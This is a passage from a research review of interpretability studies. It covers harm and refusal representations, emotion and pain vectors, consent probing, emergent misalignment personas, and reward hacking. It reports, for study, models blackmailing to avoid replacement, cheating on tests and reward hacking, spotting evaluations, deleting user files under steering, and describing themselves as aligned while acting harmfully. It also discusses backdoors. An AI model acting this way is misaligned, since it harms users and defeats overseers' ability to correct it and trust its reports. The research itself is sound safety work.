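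The same pattern appears among individual requests. Scores are scaled so that the original model averages 0 on harmless requests and 1 on harmful ones. Just before the answer, the median score was 0.39 for requests that a fine-tuned model answered and 0.62 for those it still refused. At the end of the request, the answered ones still scored 0.95. The original model's scores predicted poorly which requests the fine-tuned model would answer, so most of the answered ones were not borderline cases to begin with.

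Fine-tuning trains the model to start its answers differently, so some change just before the answer is expected. To measure this general effect, Cao and colleagues froze a probe for whether a request is long or short. Just before the answer, it retained 0.72 in models that kept refusing and 0.58 in models whose refusal weakened. The harmfulness probe retained more than this in the first group and much less in the second, so the general effect doesn't explain the result. A new harmfulness probe trained on each fine-tuned version retained 0.67 where refusal had weakened, so about half of the apparent loss came from a change in how the model arranges the information.

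The near-perfect scores depend partly on the test requests. Harmful and harmless requests come mostly from different collections, and Wang and colleagues found that probes can learn the phrasing of such collections instead of harm. Matching the requests by length left the result unchanged, but that doesn't rule out differences in vocabulary. On requests from new collections, the frozen probe's AUROC was 0.83 to 0.96 even before fine-tuning. Where refusal had weakened, median retention was 0.84 at the end of the request and 0.46 just before the answer. The two tokens therefore still differ on this harder test, but the results don't support the claim that fine-tuning leaves harmfulness completely intact.

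Another test supports the view that the two tokens carry different information. Cao and colleagues gave the original models harmless requests that look harmful, which chat models often refuse. The probe before the answer labelled 47% to 83% of them harmful, while the probe at the end of the request labelled only 1% to 6% harmful. But the end-of-request probe also detected only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from new collections, so its low false alarm rate is partly due to a threshold too strict for these requests.

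Cao and colleagues don't claim that the change before the answer causes the weaker refusal. One could test this by restoring the original activation there and checking whether the refusals return. Cao and colleagues also didn't study fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which might affect the judgement of harm differently.

### Separating harmful answers from other abilities

Post-training may also change how a model produces harmful answers. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the parameters responsible. They gave each parameter w a score

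I(w) = w · ∂L/∂w

where L is the model's loss on examples of harmful answers. Setting the parameter to zero changes the loss by about −I(w). If w is 0.2 and the derivative is −0.5, the score is −0.1, so removing the parameter raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answers less likely. The researchers set the parameters with the most negative scores to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

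Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful answers. Removing random parameters of similar size did not have this effect. The drop remained when the researchers prevented refusals, so it was not due only to the models refusing more. Removing parameters chosen from examples about malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so different kinds of harmful answer rely partly on the same parameters.

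The removal had side effects, mainly on following instructions, and the models refused more harmless questions about finance. But they could still detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Producing harmful text and recognising it therefore depend on largely different parameters, much as models represent refusal and the judgement of harm along different directions.

Orgad and colleagues removed more and more parameters from base and post-trained models and compared the fall in harmful answers with the loss of general ability. Harmful answers fell much further in the post-trained models for the same loss in ability. Removing parameters from Olmo 3 7B after pretraining or supervised fine-tuning reduced harmful answers mainly by increasing refusals. It also impaired the model's ability to write harmful answers, but only from DPO onwards.

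Orgad and colleagues conclude that post-training concentrates this ability in a smaller and more separable set of parameters. Their evidence is more direct for separability than for a smaller set, because the curves measure the damage from removing parameters, not how many the ability uses in total. Later stages also include other kinds of training, so refusal training may not be the only cause. Still, Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction training but no explicit safety training, showed no such separability once the researchers prevented refusals. The result suggests that preference training can change more than the opening words of an answer.

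### Training harm and refusal together

If a model can represent harm without refusing, developers could train it to do both at once. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, turn this idea into a loss. Let p_harm be the cosine between the activation at the request's last token and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the cosine between the activation just before the answer and the refusal direction. For a harmful request the loss is

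L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is a target. With m = 0.5, a request with p_harm = 0.7 and p_ref = 0.2 has a loss of 0 + 0.3, so training raises the refusal score and leaves the harmfulness score alone. For a harmless request, the loss penalises any positive value of either score.

A similar loss applies to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the answer, because a model sometimes represents the harm only after it starts writing. Another term rewards refusals of harmful requests, and a final one keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original model's answers. Training shifts the activations, so Chua and colleagues recompute the directions at regular intervals.

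In the original Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 and became less similar in the late layers. Training on layers 25 to 28 made them more similar in those layers and the ones that follow, with little change in earlier layers. The average success rate across several kinds of attack fell by a factor of 4.67 in this model and 4.75 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Both models also refused fewer harmless requests after the training.

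The loss links harm and refusal less directly than the name "coupling" implies, because neither of its two terms depends on the other's value. The scores rise together because the training examples call for both, so a request unlike those examples could raise one score without the other. Chua and colleagues also train the model directly on refusals, which probably accounts for some of the improvement.

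Bringing the harm and refusal directions together may also make monitoring less reliable. In an ordinary chat model, a probe at the end of the request can flag a harmful request even when the model is about to comply, because the probe's reading doesn't depend on the decision to refuse. The more the two directions overlap, the more likely such a probe is to miss harm when the model fails to refuse.

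## Wellbeing, distress and consent

Refusing a dangerous request prevents one kind of harm, but models also talk to people who are grieving, frightened or about to make a bad decision. Four things matter in such conversations: whether the content is pleasant, which emotion the text expresses, whether the user is in distress now, and what would be good for the user. They often come apart:

| The user | Pleasant content | Emotion in the text | Distressed now | What would be good for them |
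|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feels great after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol for pain | Yes | Happiness | No | Urgent medical help |
| Wants a heartbroken letter in a novel proofread | No | A character's grief | No | Good proofreading |
| Asks what to do with the things of a dog that died today | No | None stated | Probably | Comfort and practical advice |
| Hates the painful physiotherapy that is healing a knee | No | Frustration | A little | Probably more physiotherapy |

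There is good evidence that models represent pleasantness and expressed emotion, partial evidence that they represent a user's present distress, and almost no evidence that they represent what would be good for the user.

Emotion expressed in a text is easy to detect in a model's activations. *TEMPER* (2026) compared 900 quantitative problems with emotional and neutral rewordings of them. In four models, emotional rewording moved the final layer's activations three to four times as far as neutral rewording did. A linear probe also picked out the emotional versions almost perfectly, though it could have done so from emotional vocabulary alone.

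### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A harder test is whether a model tracks an emotion that the text never names. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each one, in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onwards. The vector for emotion e is

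vₑ = mₑ − (1/171) Σ mₖ

where mₑ is the mean activation over the stories for e, and the sum runs over all 171 emotions. They also removed the main axes along which emotionally neutral text varies. Because of the subtraction, the vector for sadness reflects what sets sadness apart from fear, joy and the rest. It is not a detector of emotional text in general.

The vectors differ most in pleasantness. That axis accounts for 26% of their variation and correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of the same emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising and expect much simpler models of word meaning to give a similar arrangement.

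The vectors also respond to situations. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, and only the dose changes between versions. In late layers, the "terrified" vector was more active at 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg, so it reflects the danger of the situation rather than the user's stated mood.

### Whose emotion the model represents

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the model represents two speakers' emotions separately, using dialogues in which a human and an AI assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion. From each speaker's turns, they built vectors for the human's emotion and for the assistant's. The vectors for the current speaker's emotion were closely matched whether the human or the assistant was speaking. The same was true of the vectors for the listener's emotion, but these were nearly at right angles to the vectors for the speaker's emotion.

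The model therefore represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's, but the study found no directions reserved for its own role as the assistant. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave much the same vectors. The vectors represent the emotion relevant to the next few words, not one character's mood throughout a conversation. On eight prompts where the reply should differ in tone from the message, the readings just before the reply predicted the reply's emotion well (r = 0.87) but barely correlated with the readings at the end of the user's message (r = 0.11).

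A monitor for distressed users would therefore have to read the speaker vectors during the user's message, or the listener vectors during the reply. Neither is a clean measure, since the listener vectors also seem to include how the speaker might react. Hidden distress is even harder to detect. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe on dialogues that included characters who conceal what they feel. The probe identified the hidden emotion 76% of the time, compared with 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little visible emotion, so it had probably learned patterns specific to its training dialogues.

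### What steering changed

Steering experiments show that the emotion vectors influence the model's behaviour. The table gives results for a steering vector 5% as long as a typical activation. The blackmail test used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version so often identifies the scenario as a test that it doesn't blackmail anyone.

| Behaviour | No steering | Towards desperate | Away from calm | Towards calm |
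|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmailing an executive to avoid replacement | 22% | 72% | 66% | 0% |
| Cheating on an impossible coding task | 30% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Vectors of equal length pushed behaviour in opposite directions, so general disruption of the model can't explain the results. The pleasantness of the emotion can't explain them either, because adding happiness and adding sadness both reduced blackmail. Steering towards desperation made the model cheat more often on the coding task, even when its written reasoning looked calm.

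Sofroniew and colleagues steered a model's reply to a user who claimed that their paintings predict the future and was now afraid to paint disasters. Without steering, the model politely disagreed and suggested a way to test the belief. With the "loving" vector added, it called the paintings a gift and encouraged the user. A vector for warmth evidently does not also represent what is good for the user, so a developer who steered towards warmth could make a vulnerable user worse off.

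### What pretraining and post-training contributed

Most of the emotional structure probably comes from pretraining. When Sofroniew and colleagues applied the same vectors to the base model, its readings correlated with the finished model's at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally charged ones. In readings taken just before the reply, post-training raised brooding, gloomy and reflective emotions and lowered playful, exuberant and spiteful ones. The changes were similar for neutral and charged prompts (r = 0.90), which suggests a general shift in the assistant's tone, with little that is specific to users in difficulty.

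The comparison uses one set of vectors for both models, so it doesn't show whether post-training changed the directions themselves. Building separate vectors from the base model, as Du and colleagues did for truth, would show that.

### Self-harm posts and present distress

Developers want to detect self-harm more than any other form of distress. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026) trained linear probes at every layer of four instruction-tuned models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using two collections of posts labelled for self-harm. Each model's best AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.82 on one collection and between 0.92 and 0.97 on the other.

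Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros conclude that information about self-harm "crystallizes" at 93% to 97% of the network's depth. The best layer was the last one in six of the eight combinations of model and collection, and the next to last in the other two. But the concept can also be present earlier. In Llama 3.2 3B, the difference-in-means direction separated the second collection best at layer 14 of 28. The method may also favour late layers, because the probes have a fixed penalty on large weights. Late layers usually have larger activations, so probes there can use smaller weights. They did not rescale the activations to remove this advantage.

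The probes' mistakes are more informative than their scores, because they show that the probes follow the usual vocabulary of self-harm at least as much as the writer's state. The probes missed self-harm posts that used figurative language, referred to pop culture, or had a legal or news context. They wrongly flagged mental health advocacy, posts that opened with a content warning, and descriptions of someone else's crisis. The study didn't compare the probes with a classifier that uses only the words, so we can't tell how much the activations add. It also didn't test base models, so it doesn't show which stage of training is responsible for what the probes detect.

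Minimal pairs would help here too, such as a message in which the user says "I can't go on" and one in which the user quotes the same words from a song. A probe should separate the two if it detects the user's present distress, but not if it detects only the topic.

### The pain axis

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a representation of harm to the model itself. They wrote 200 sentences, half about pain (physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive) and half about other things, such as fear or harmless bodily sensations. For each of 25 models, they computed a separate direction from the difference in means between the two halves, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00 on held-out sentences. The directions worked about as well in the 11 base models as in the 14 post-trained ones, which is more direct evidence for an origin in pretraining than the emotion study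 provides.

It is less clear how distinct pain is from other unpleasant states. The pain direction has a cosine of only 0.21 with the direction for negative emotion, but the contrast set for pain includes sentences about negative emotion, which lowers the cosine. When Tagliabue and colleagues used the same neutral sentences as the baseline for both directions, the cosine was 0.77, but sharing a baseline inflates it. The real overlap is probably between these two values.

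They then scored 420 short conversations, in standard deviations from each model's average. The pain axis averaged 0.43 when the user insulted, threatened or manipulated the model, −0.35 in neutral conversations, and −0.60 when the user described their own suffering. The directions for fear and negative emotion were higher when users described their suffering (0.38 and 0.29) than when they mistreated the model (0.16 and 0.23). These two directions are the closest these studies come to a representation of a user's present distress, although they may be responding to the distinctive vocabulary of conversations about grief and abuse. A developer who looked for users in pain by their high scores on the pain axis would miss them, because conversations with users who had a migraine or a broken arm scored lowest of all 21 types.

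Whether the axis singles out harm to the model depends on the layer. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, aimed the same 20 insults and threats at the assistant, a coworker or the user. The axis responded most to harm aimed at the assistant in 15 of 64 layers in Qwen2.5-32B, mainly early ones, and in only 3 of 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B. In the late layers of all three models tested, it responded more to harm aimed at other people.

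None of this is evidence that a model feels pain. In *What the ‘AI Torture Chamber’ Debate Got Wrong About the Research*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the axis may simply represent the next speaker's position. An insult is directed at the next speaker, whereas a user's broken arm is an injury to someone else. Tagliabue and colleagues agree that their test can't distinguish the model's own pain from the current speaker's, and say they have not shown that the axis is consciously experienced. Salvaggio's explanation also fits Anthropic's finding that emotion vectors track the current speaker rather than a particular character.

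Steering a model by adding a "pain direction" to its activations doesn't make it act much like a creature seeking relief from pain either. Tagliabue and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models to stop denying that they have feelings, then offered them pairs of buttons. With the pain direction added, the 32-billion-parameter model chose to delete the user's family photos over doing nothing 75% of the time, compared with 13% for random directions and 0% without steering. But the steered model pressed a free pain-relief button less often than the unsteered one (56% against 86%). When asked which of two buttons was better and which was worse, it often gave the harmful one as the answer to both questions. The direction seems to disrupt the model's avoidance of harm without making it seek relief. An early version of the paper said that models cause harm to relieve pain, but the team later withdrew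 that claim.

Ferrara added the pain direction to Qwen2.5-32B in 2,880 trials and asked the model what had changed. Its answers never mentioned pain, though a probe could still distinguish pain from sadness almost perfectly at the start of the answer. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that a representation is inactive. Even when a representation is active, that is not good evidence that the model feels anything.

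### What would be good for the user

A direction that represents what is good for the user would have to activate more strongly for painful physiotherapy than for a pleasant overdose. None of the vectors above has passed such a test. The response to the Tylenol dose comes closest, because it runs against the user's stated mood, but fear of a dangerous situation would also explain it. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* describes a representation, already present in base models, of how well things are going relative to the model's own goals, which can conflict with the user's interests.

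The models' behaviour hints that post-training matters. One user in the Anthropic study had stopped talking to most people because the chatbot understood them better. The base model's reply expressed concern but also hope of maintaining "our special connection", while the post-trained model's reply called the isolation a warning sign. To test whether an internal representation contributes to this difference, researchers could use examples of both cheerful and miserable users, with some in each group doing something that helps them and others doing something that harms them. A probe for benefit then couldn't succeed by detecting mood.

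### Consent

The same act can be a favour or a violation depending on whether the person affected consents. A search of arXiv, the main archive of AI papers, found no study that probes language models for a representation of consent. The closest work, *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (Wang, Xiong and Shu, 2026), concerns privacy. It starts from the theory that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the type of information, who receives it, and the terms on which it is shared, such as explicit permission. The study varied each factor separately over five values in four models, and found a set of directions for each. Each set classified the values of its own factor almost perfectly but did no better than guessing (20%) on the other two factors.

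This shows that models can represent the terms of sharing separately from the recipient. It doesn't isolate consent, because permission is only one of the terms and each value of the terms has its own wording that a classifier could learn. The models also disclosed secrets in 24% to 39% of 270 confidentiality scenarios. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along the direction for terms alone raised its disclosure rate from 24% to 53%, so that direction fails the use test by itself. Steering along all three factors together cut the rate from 24% to 3%.

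*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that activations in the middle and late layers cluster by what a user has permission to see. Permission here means authorisation to access information, as in a company database, which doesn't require anyone's consent.

The evidence about behaviour is better. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) repeated a published experiment on consent obtained by lies, using independent sessions of language models in place of people. Some lies are material, which means they affect the decision, such as a false claim that a used car has never crashed. Others are about what the transaction is, such as passing off a loan agreement as a petition. People judge that material lies matter more to the person deceived than lies about the transaction, but undermine consent less. The models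 reproduced this odd pattern, which legal textbooks don't teach. They must have learned something about how people talk about consent, but similar answers could come from a dedicated representation of consent or from a general sense of what counts as fraud.

### A test for consent

A probing study could use pairs of stories in which the act stays the same and only the permission changes:

| Activity | With permission | Without permission |
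|---|---|---|
| Borrowing | Tom said Maya could take his bike but not his car. She took the bike. | Tom said Maya could take his car but not his bike. She took the bike. |
| Surgery | The patient agreed to surgery on her left knee but not her right. The surgeon operated on the left. | The patient agreed to surgery on her right knee but not her left. The surgeon operated on the left. |
| Tattoo | The client agreed to a tattoo on his arm but not his back. The artist tattooed his arm. | The client agreed to a tattoo on his back but not his arm. The artist tattooed his arm. |

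Both stories in a pair contain exactly the same words, so a bag-of-words classifier can't do better than 50%. In these examples the permitted object always comes first, so a classifier that uses word order could still take a shortcut. Half of the pairs should therefore name the forbidden object first.

Harm needs its own control, since acts without permission usually hurt someone. Suppose that permission, harm and illegality each add a fixed vector to the activation:

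h = m + P·p + H·q + L·r

Let P be +1 if an act has permission and −1 if not, let H be +1 if it causes harm and −1 if not, and let L do the same for illegality. In ordinary text, perhaps 90% of acts without permission are harmful, compared with 10% of acts with it, so H averages 0.8 without permission and −0.8 with it. If p and q are the directions for permission and harm, and illegality is balanced, the difference in means is 2p − 1.6q. Nearly half of the supposed consent direction could therefore be harm. If harm is equally common on both sides, q cancels and only 2p remains. Researchers can balance harm by varying how each story ends, so that the bike comes back clean or broken, the knee heals or becomes infected, and the tattoo looks good or leaves a scar.

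Legality is harder to balance, because operating on people or tattooing them without their consent is nearly always a crime. Illegal acts with consent are easy to find, such as a tattoo from an unlicensed studio. For legal acts without consent, the stories could include an invented law that lets surgeons choose which knee to treat.

The researcher would train the probe on two activities and test it on the third. Asking the model directly whether the person had agreed would also help, because a model that can't follow the story can't represent whether the person gave permission.

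| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The model answers correctly, but the probe is at chance even within one activity | Permission may be present in a form a linear probe can't read |
| The probe works within each activity but not on the third | The model tracks lending, medical and other permissions separately |
| The probe works on all three, but its score also shifts with harm or illegality | The direction is at least partly one for wrongdoing |
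| The probe works on all three, and harm and illegality barely matter | The model represents permission as a fact, distinct from harm and law |
| Steering along that direction also changes whether the model calls the act wrong, but not acts that need nobody's permission | The model uses permission in its moral judgements |

Only the last two results together would meet the standard for a dedicated representation. Running the probe on Olmo 3's checkpoints would then show whether the representation formed in pretraining or later.

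Permission alone is not valid consent, because people can agree under pressure or after being deceived. Arbel's two kinds of lie could help test whether the direction tracks this difference. The surgeon could lie about the operation's success rate or describe the operation as a scan, and the patient could agree in each case. If the direction tracks only agreement, both deceived patients should score as high as one who heard the truth. If it tracks valid consent as people judge it, both should score lower, and the patient who expected a scan should score lowest.

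## Character traits after narrow fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 follow whoever is speaking, but a character trait such as malice should last from one topic to the next. Models sometimes pick up such traits from training on something else. For example, a model trained on bad code can start giving malicious advice, and one trained to pass tests can learn to cheat. The later training may create the trait, or the model may have already learned to represent malice, flattery and cheating from the many characters in pretraining text who behave this way, and later training only makes it act like them.

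| | Later training creates the trait | Later training calls on an existing one |
|---|---|---|
| Before that training | No direction in the model produces the trait | Adding some direction already produces it |
| Speed | A broad change takes enough training to build a concept | A broad change can begin within a few steps |
| Generalisation | Mostly to topics like those in the training data | To unrelated topics, and in much the same way for different training data |

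A mixture is also possible. A model could learn a concept of malice in pretraining and still need new connections before that concept affects its answers as an assistant.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned chat model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the code itself can't be the whole cause.

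Nadaf compares two explanations for why narrow training changes a model's behaviour more broadly. On the inference account, bad answers are evidence about the writer's character, and the model changes its estimate of that character, which affects every topic. On the accumulation account, training adjusts whatever parameters help with the narrow task, and some of them happen to affect other behaviour.

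The inference account predicts that spreading the same number of bad answers over more subjects will make the misalignment worse, while the accumulation account predicts that it will dilute the effect. To see why inference predicts this, suppose 1% of writers are malicious and give bad advice on everything, while any other writer has a 10% chance of being bad at a given subject. After reading bad medical advice, the probability that the writer is malicious is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1), or 9%. After bad advice on four subjects, it is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1⁴), or 99%. Nadaf found that variety did make the misalignment worse, by more than could be explained by merging four separately trained models or by the variety of the data alone.

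### Removing a persona during training

Nadaf looked for a representation of the writer's character in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations should reflect how the model represents the speaker. For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference, which together form a subspace.

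On average, 51% of one subject's subspace lay within another's, compared with 0.08% (4/5,120) for random subspaces of the model's 5,120 dimensions. The random baseline is easy to exceed because the prompts for all four subjects contrast recklessness with caution. Subspaces for formal and casual style overlapped even more across subjects, at 80%. The shared persona subspace's low overlap with the style subspace (18%) and the topic subspace (10%) is more informative.

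To test whether fine-tuning uses these directions, Nadaf removed them from the activations throughout training:

h' = h − UUᵀh

The columns of U are unit directions that span the subspace, so the formula subtracts the part of h that lies within it. This step reduced the fine-tuned model's rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. In a separate experiment, adding the persona directions to the model without any fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned at the highest strength.

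This is the best evidence here that fine-tuning uses something the model already has. But removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning to give bad medical advice, so it had no narrow behaviour to generalise. The result therefore doesn't show that the subspace is specifically what causes the generalisation. The success of adding the directions is also less surprising than it looks, because Nadaf built them from prompts that describe a reckless speaker.

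The evidence on speed is weaker. Nadaf calculated how the first training step would change the log probability of a misaligned answer relative to an aligned one. A step on insecure code favoured the misaligned answer more than a step on the same code with an educational purpose in 69% of 75 groups of test prompts. But the difference between the two datasets was only about 7% of their shared effect, and ordinary chat data favoured the misaligned answer slightly more than insecure code did. The first step also predicted later changes well (r = 0.77 to 0.80), though mostly because some prompts are easy to shift whatever the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also found that fine-tuned models are more misaligned on some questions than on others.

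The model's own answers also did not show the well-known contrast between insecure code and its educational version. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The inference account may still be right about larger models or other data, but here the difference in purpose appeared only in the calculated training step.

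### Persona features and vectors

Other groups have found similar representations after fine-tuning. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes a 2025 OpenAI study that identified features for a "misaligned persona" and found that they mediate emergent misalignment. It also cites work showing that models fine-tuned on different datasets converge on similar representations of misaligned behaviour. One would expect both results if the datasets all activate the same existing trait.

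*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked the attention heads of three misaligned models by their contribution and found that three of the top five were the same in all of them. Replacing the contributions of the selected heads with those of the base model greatly reduced misaligned answers, more than replacing random heads from the same layers did, and left the answers as coherent as before. All three models came from the same base, so the result can't show that unrelated models would use corresponding heads, but it suggests that separate fine-tuning runs modified the same existing parts of that base.

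None of these results establishes that the trait comes from pretraining. Nadaf's subspace, for example, comes from a model that had already finished assistant training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) partly addresses this by extracting persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, from successive pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. The study extracted vectors for four traits, used each one to steer the final base model and the finished Instruct model, and measured how much the trait increased in their answers.

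Vectors from early in Olmo 3's pretraining still steered the finished assistant, though the vectors kept changing for a while before stabilising. These early checkpoints come before midtraining, so the assistant-style text used in midtraining can't be the source of the vectors. This fairly directly supports the view that post-training draws out personas already learned in pretraining.

This finding doesn't quite settle the question for emergent misalignment, because a direction can steer a model towards a trait even if fine-tuning produces the trait in another way. Repeating Nadaf's removal experiment with directions from a base model would connect the two findings. If fine-tuning on bad advice then no longer caused misalignment, but the model could still learn the bad advice, there would be little reason to keep the rival hypothesis.

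Flattery is harder to assess because none of these fine-tuning experiments trained a model to flatter. Adding the "loving" vector to Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it praise a user's delusion, so at least one existing direction can produce flattery. It is not known whether training a model to please people strengthens that direction.

### How consistent the resulting persona is

If fine-tuning selects a malicious character, the model should both act maliciously and describe itself as malicious. Weckauff and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six datasets. They asked each model 350 questions, ten times each, about subjects such as stereotypes and dangerous advice, and had GPT-4o mini rate the answers. They also showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which one it resembled.

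| Fine-tuning data | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, extreme sports, bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the first three models coherent personas and the other three inverted personas. The same split appeared when each model had to pick out its own answer from a pair. The model trained on financial advice correctly picked 99% of its harmful answers. The one trained on insecure code correctly picked 97% of its harmless answers but only 14% of its harmful ones. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar but weaker split after the same training.

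So "the malicious persona" is too simple a description of what fine-tuning activates. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some datasets strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour without strengthening those behind self-description. Alternatively, an inverted persona could be a coherent deceitful one, since a programmer who secretly sabotages code would also claim to be trustworthy. Asking the model about itself can't show which explanation is right.

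The activations partly support the idea of separate traits. Within each model, the direction for harmful answers was nearly at right angles to the direction for the model describing itself as misaligned, and a probe for one didn't reliably detect the other. Each kind of probe transferred well across models, however. Weckauff and colleagues trained a probe for harmful answers on each of the six models and tested it on the other five. All 30 combinations scored above chance, with the best results between layers 32 and 48 of 64. Probes for self-description transferred even better.

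The harm directions only partly separated the coherent models from the inverted ones. Cosines were 0.65 to 0.81 among the three coherent models and 0.81 between the inverted models trained on legal and security advice. But the direction from the medical model, which was coherent, also had cosines of 0.70 to 0.72 with the directions from those two inverted models.

This transfer is weaker evidence for a shared persona than it first appears. Each activation was averaged over the tokens of the answer, so a probe could work by recognising harmful text the model had just written, which any version of Qwen might represent in the same way, whatever its character. Running the probes while the original model reads the same harmful answers would test this. If they worked equally well there, they would be detecting the content of the answers. A probe that predicted harmful behaviour from the question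 alone would be better evidence of a persona.

### What fine-tuning does to neurons

A direction can stay the same while the parts of the model that write to it change. Two posts from Anthropic's fellows programme, published in November 2026, therefore examine individual neurons in the multi-layer perceptrons. Such a neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how strongly it is active:

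Δh = Σ aᵢwᵢ

Here aᵢ is the activity of neuron i and wᵢ is its output vector. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that what a neuron adds is usually much clearer than what activates it. Researchers have often regarded neurons as hard to interpret because the same neuron responds to unrelated texts. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of a Gospel, but in both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

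Fine-tuning could change when a neuron is active, which would alter aᵢ, or what the neuron contributes, which would alter wᵢ. For example, a neuron that adds contempt when the model writes a villain's lines might become active when the model answers a user. Fine-tuning would then be reusing an existing function. If the neuron's output vector turned towards a new concept, fine-tuning would have created a new function.

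*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares every neuron in a fine-tuned open-weight model with the same neuron in its base version. Shone and Dunlap apply the method to models with emergent misalignment, models with a backdoor that makes them misbehave only when a certain trigger appears, and models that have undergone subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs seem unrelated to it. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining. The comparison also helps auditors discover hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a model.

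That agrees with the persona vectors, but some reuse of neurons is almost guaranteed. Fine-tuning is short compared with pretraining and moves most parameters only slightly, so most output vectors will look similar afterwards. Small changes can still add up. If 1,000 equally active neurons each contribute 0.01 more of a new direction, the total is 10, though no single neuron's function has visibly changed. One could address this objection by restoring only the reused neurons to their earlier state and checking whether the trait disappears. The choice of earlier model also matters, since a comparison with a chat model can't show that a function arose in pretraining.

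Shone and Dunlap also tested unlearning methods, which fine-tune a model to forget a subject, in this case knowledge useful for cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. These results also suggest that fine-tuning more readily changes when a model uses its knowledge than the knowledge itself. Similarly, harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals while harmfulness can still be decoded from its internal representations.

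### Reward hacking

Reinforcement learning might be different, because it rewards results instead of training the model on examples of how to behave. If a program gives full marks for passing a set of tests, a model can raise its score by finding the answers or by exploiting a fault in the tests. This is called reward hacking. In an extreme case in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

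Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) looks for an internal signal of reward hacking. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. Its researchers then wrote simple synthetic code examples and obtained a direction from the difference in means. Probes for the signal detected cases that another language model missed when it read the agent's written reasoning, and also worked well outside their training data.

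To test whether the direction represents cheating or only something that tends to go with it, Goodfire searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. One passage is about computer makers who design processors to do well on speed tests without being fast in normal use. Another describes a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, but cheated by hiding information in the maps. Neither passage is code, so the direction responds to more than the format of the examples used to find it.

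The two passages narrow down what the direction might represent but don't settle it. Both are about computing and a goal that someone satisfies in the wrong way, so a direction for technical tests or for unexpected solutions could also respond to them. The strongest matches are also weak evidence about false alarms. Ruling those out would require passages about honest tests that activate the signal less.

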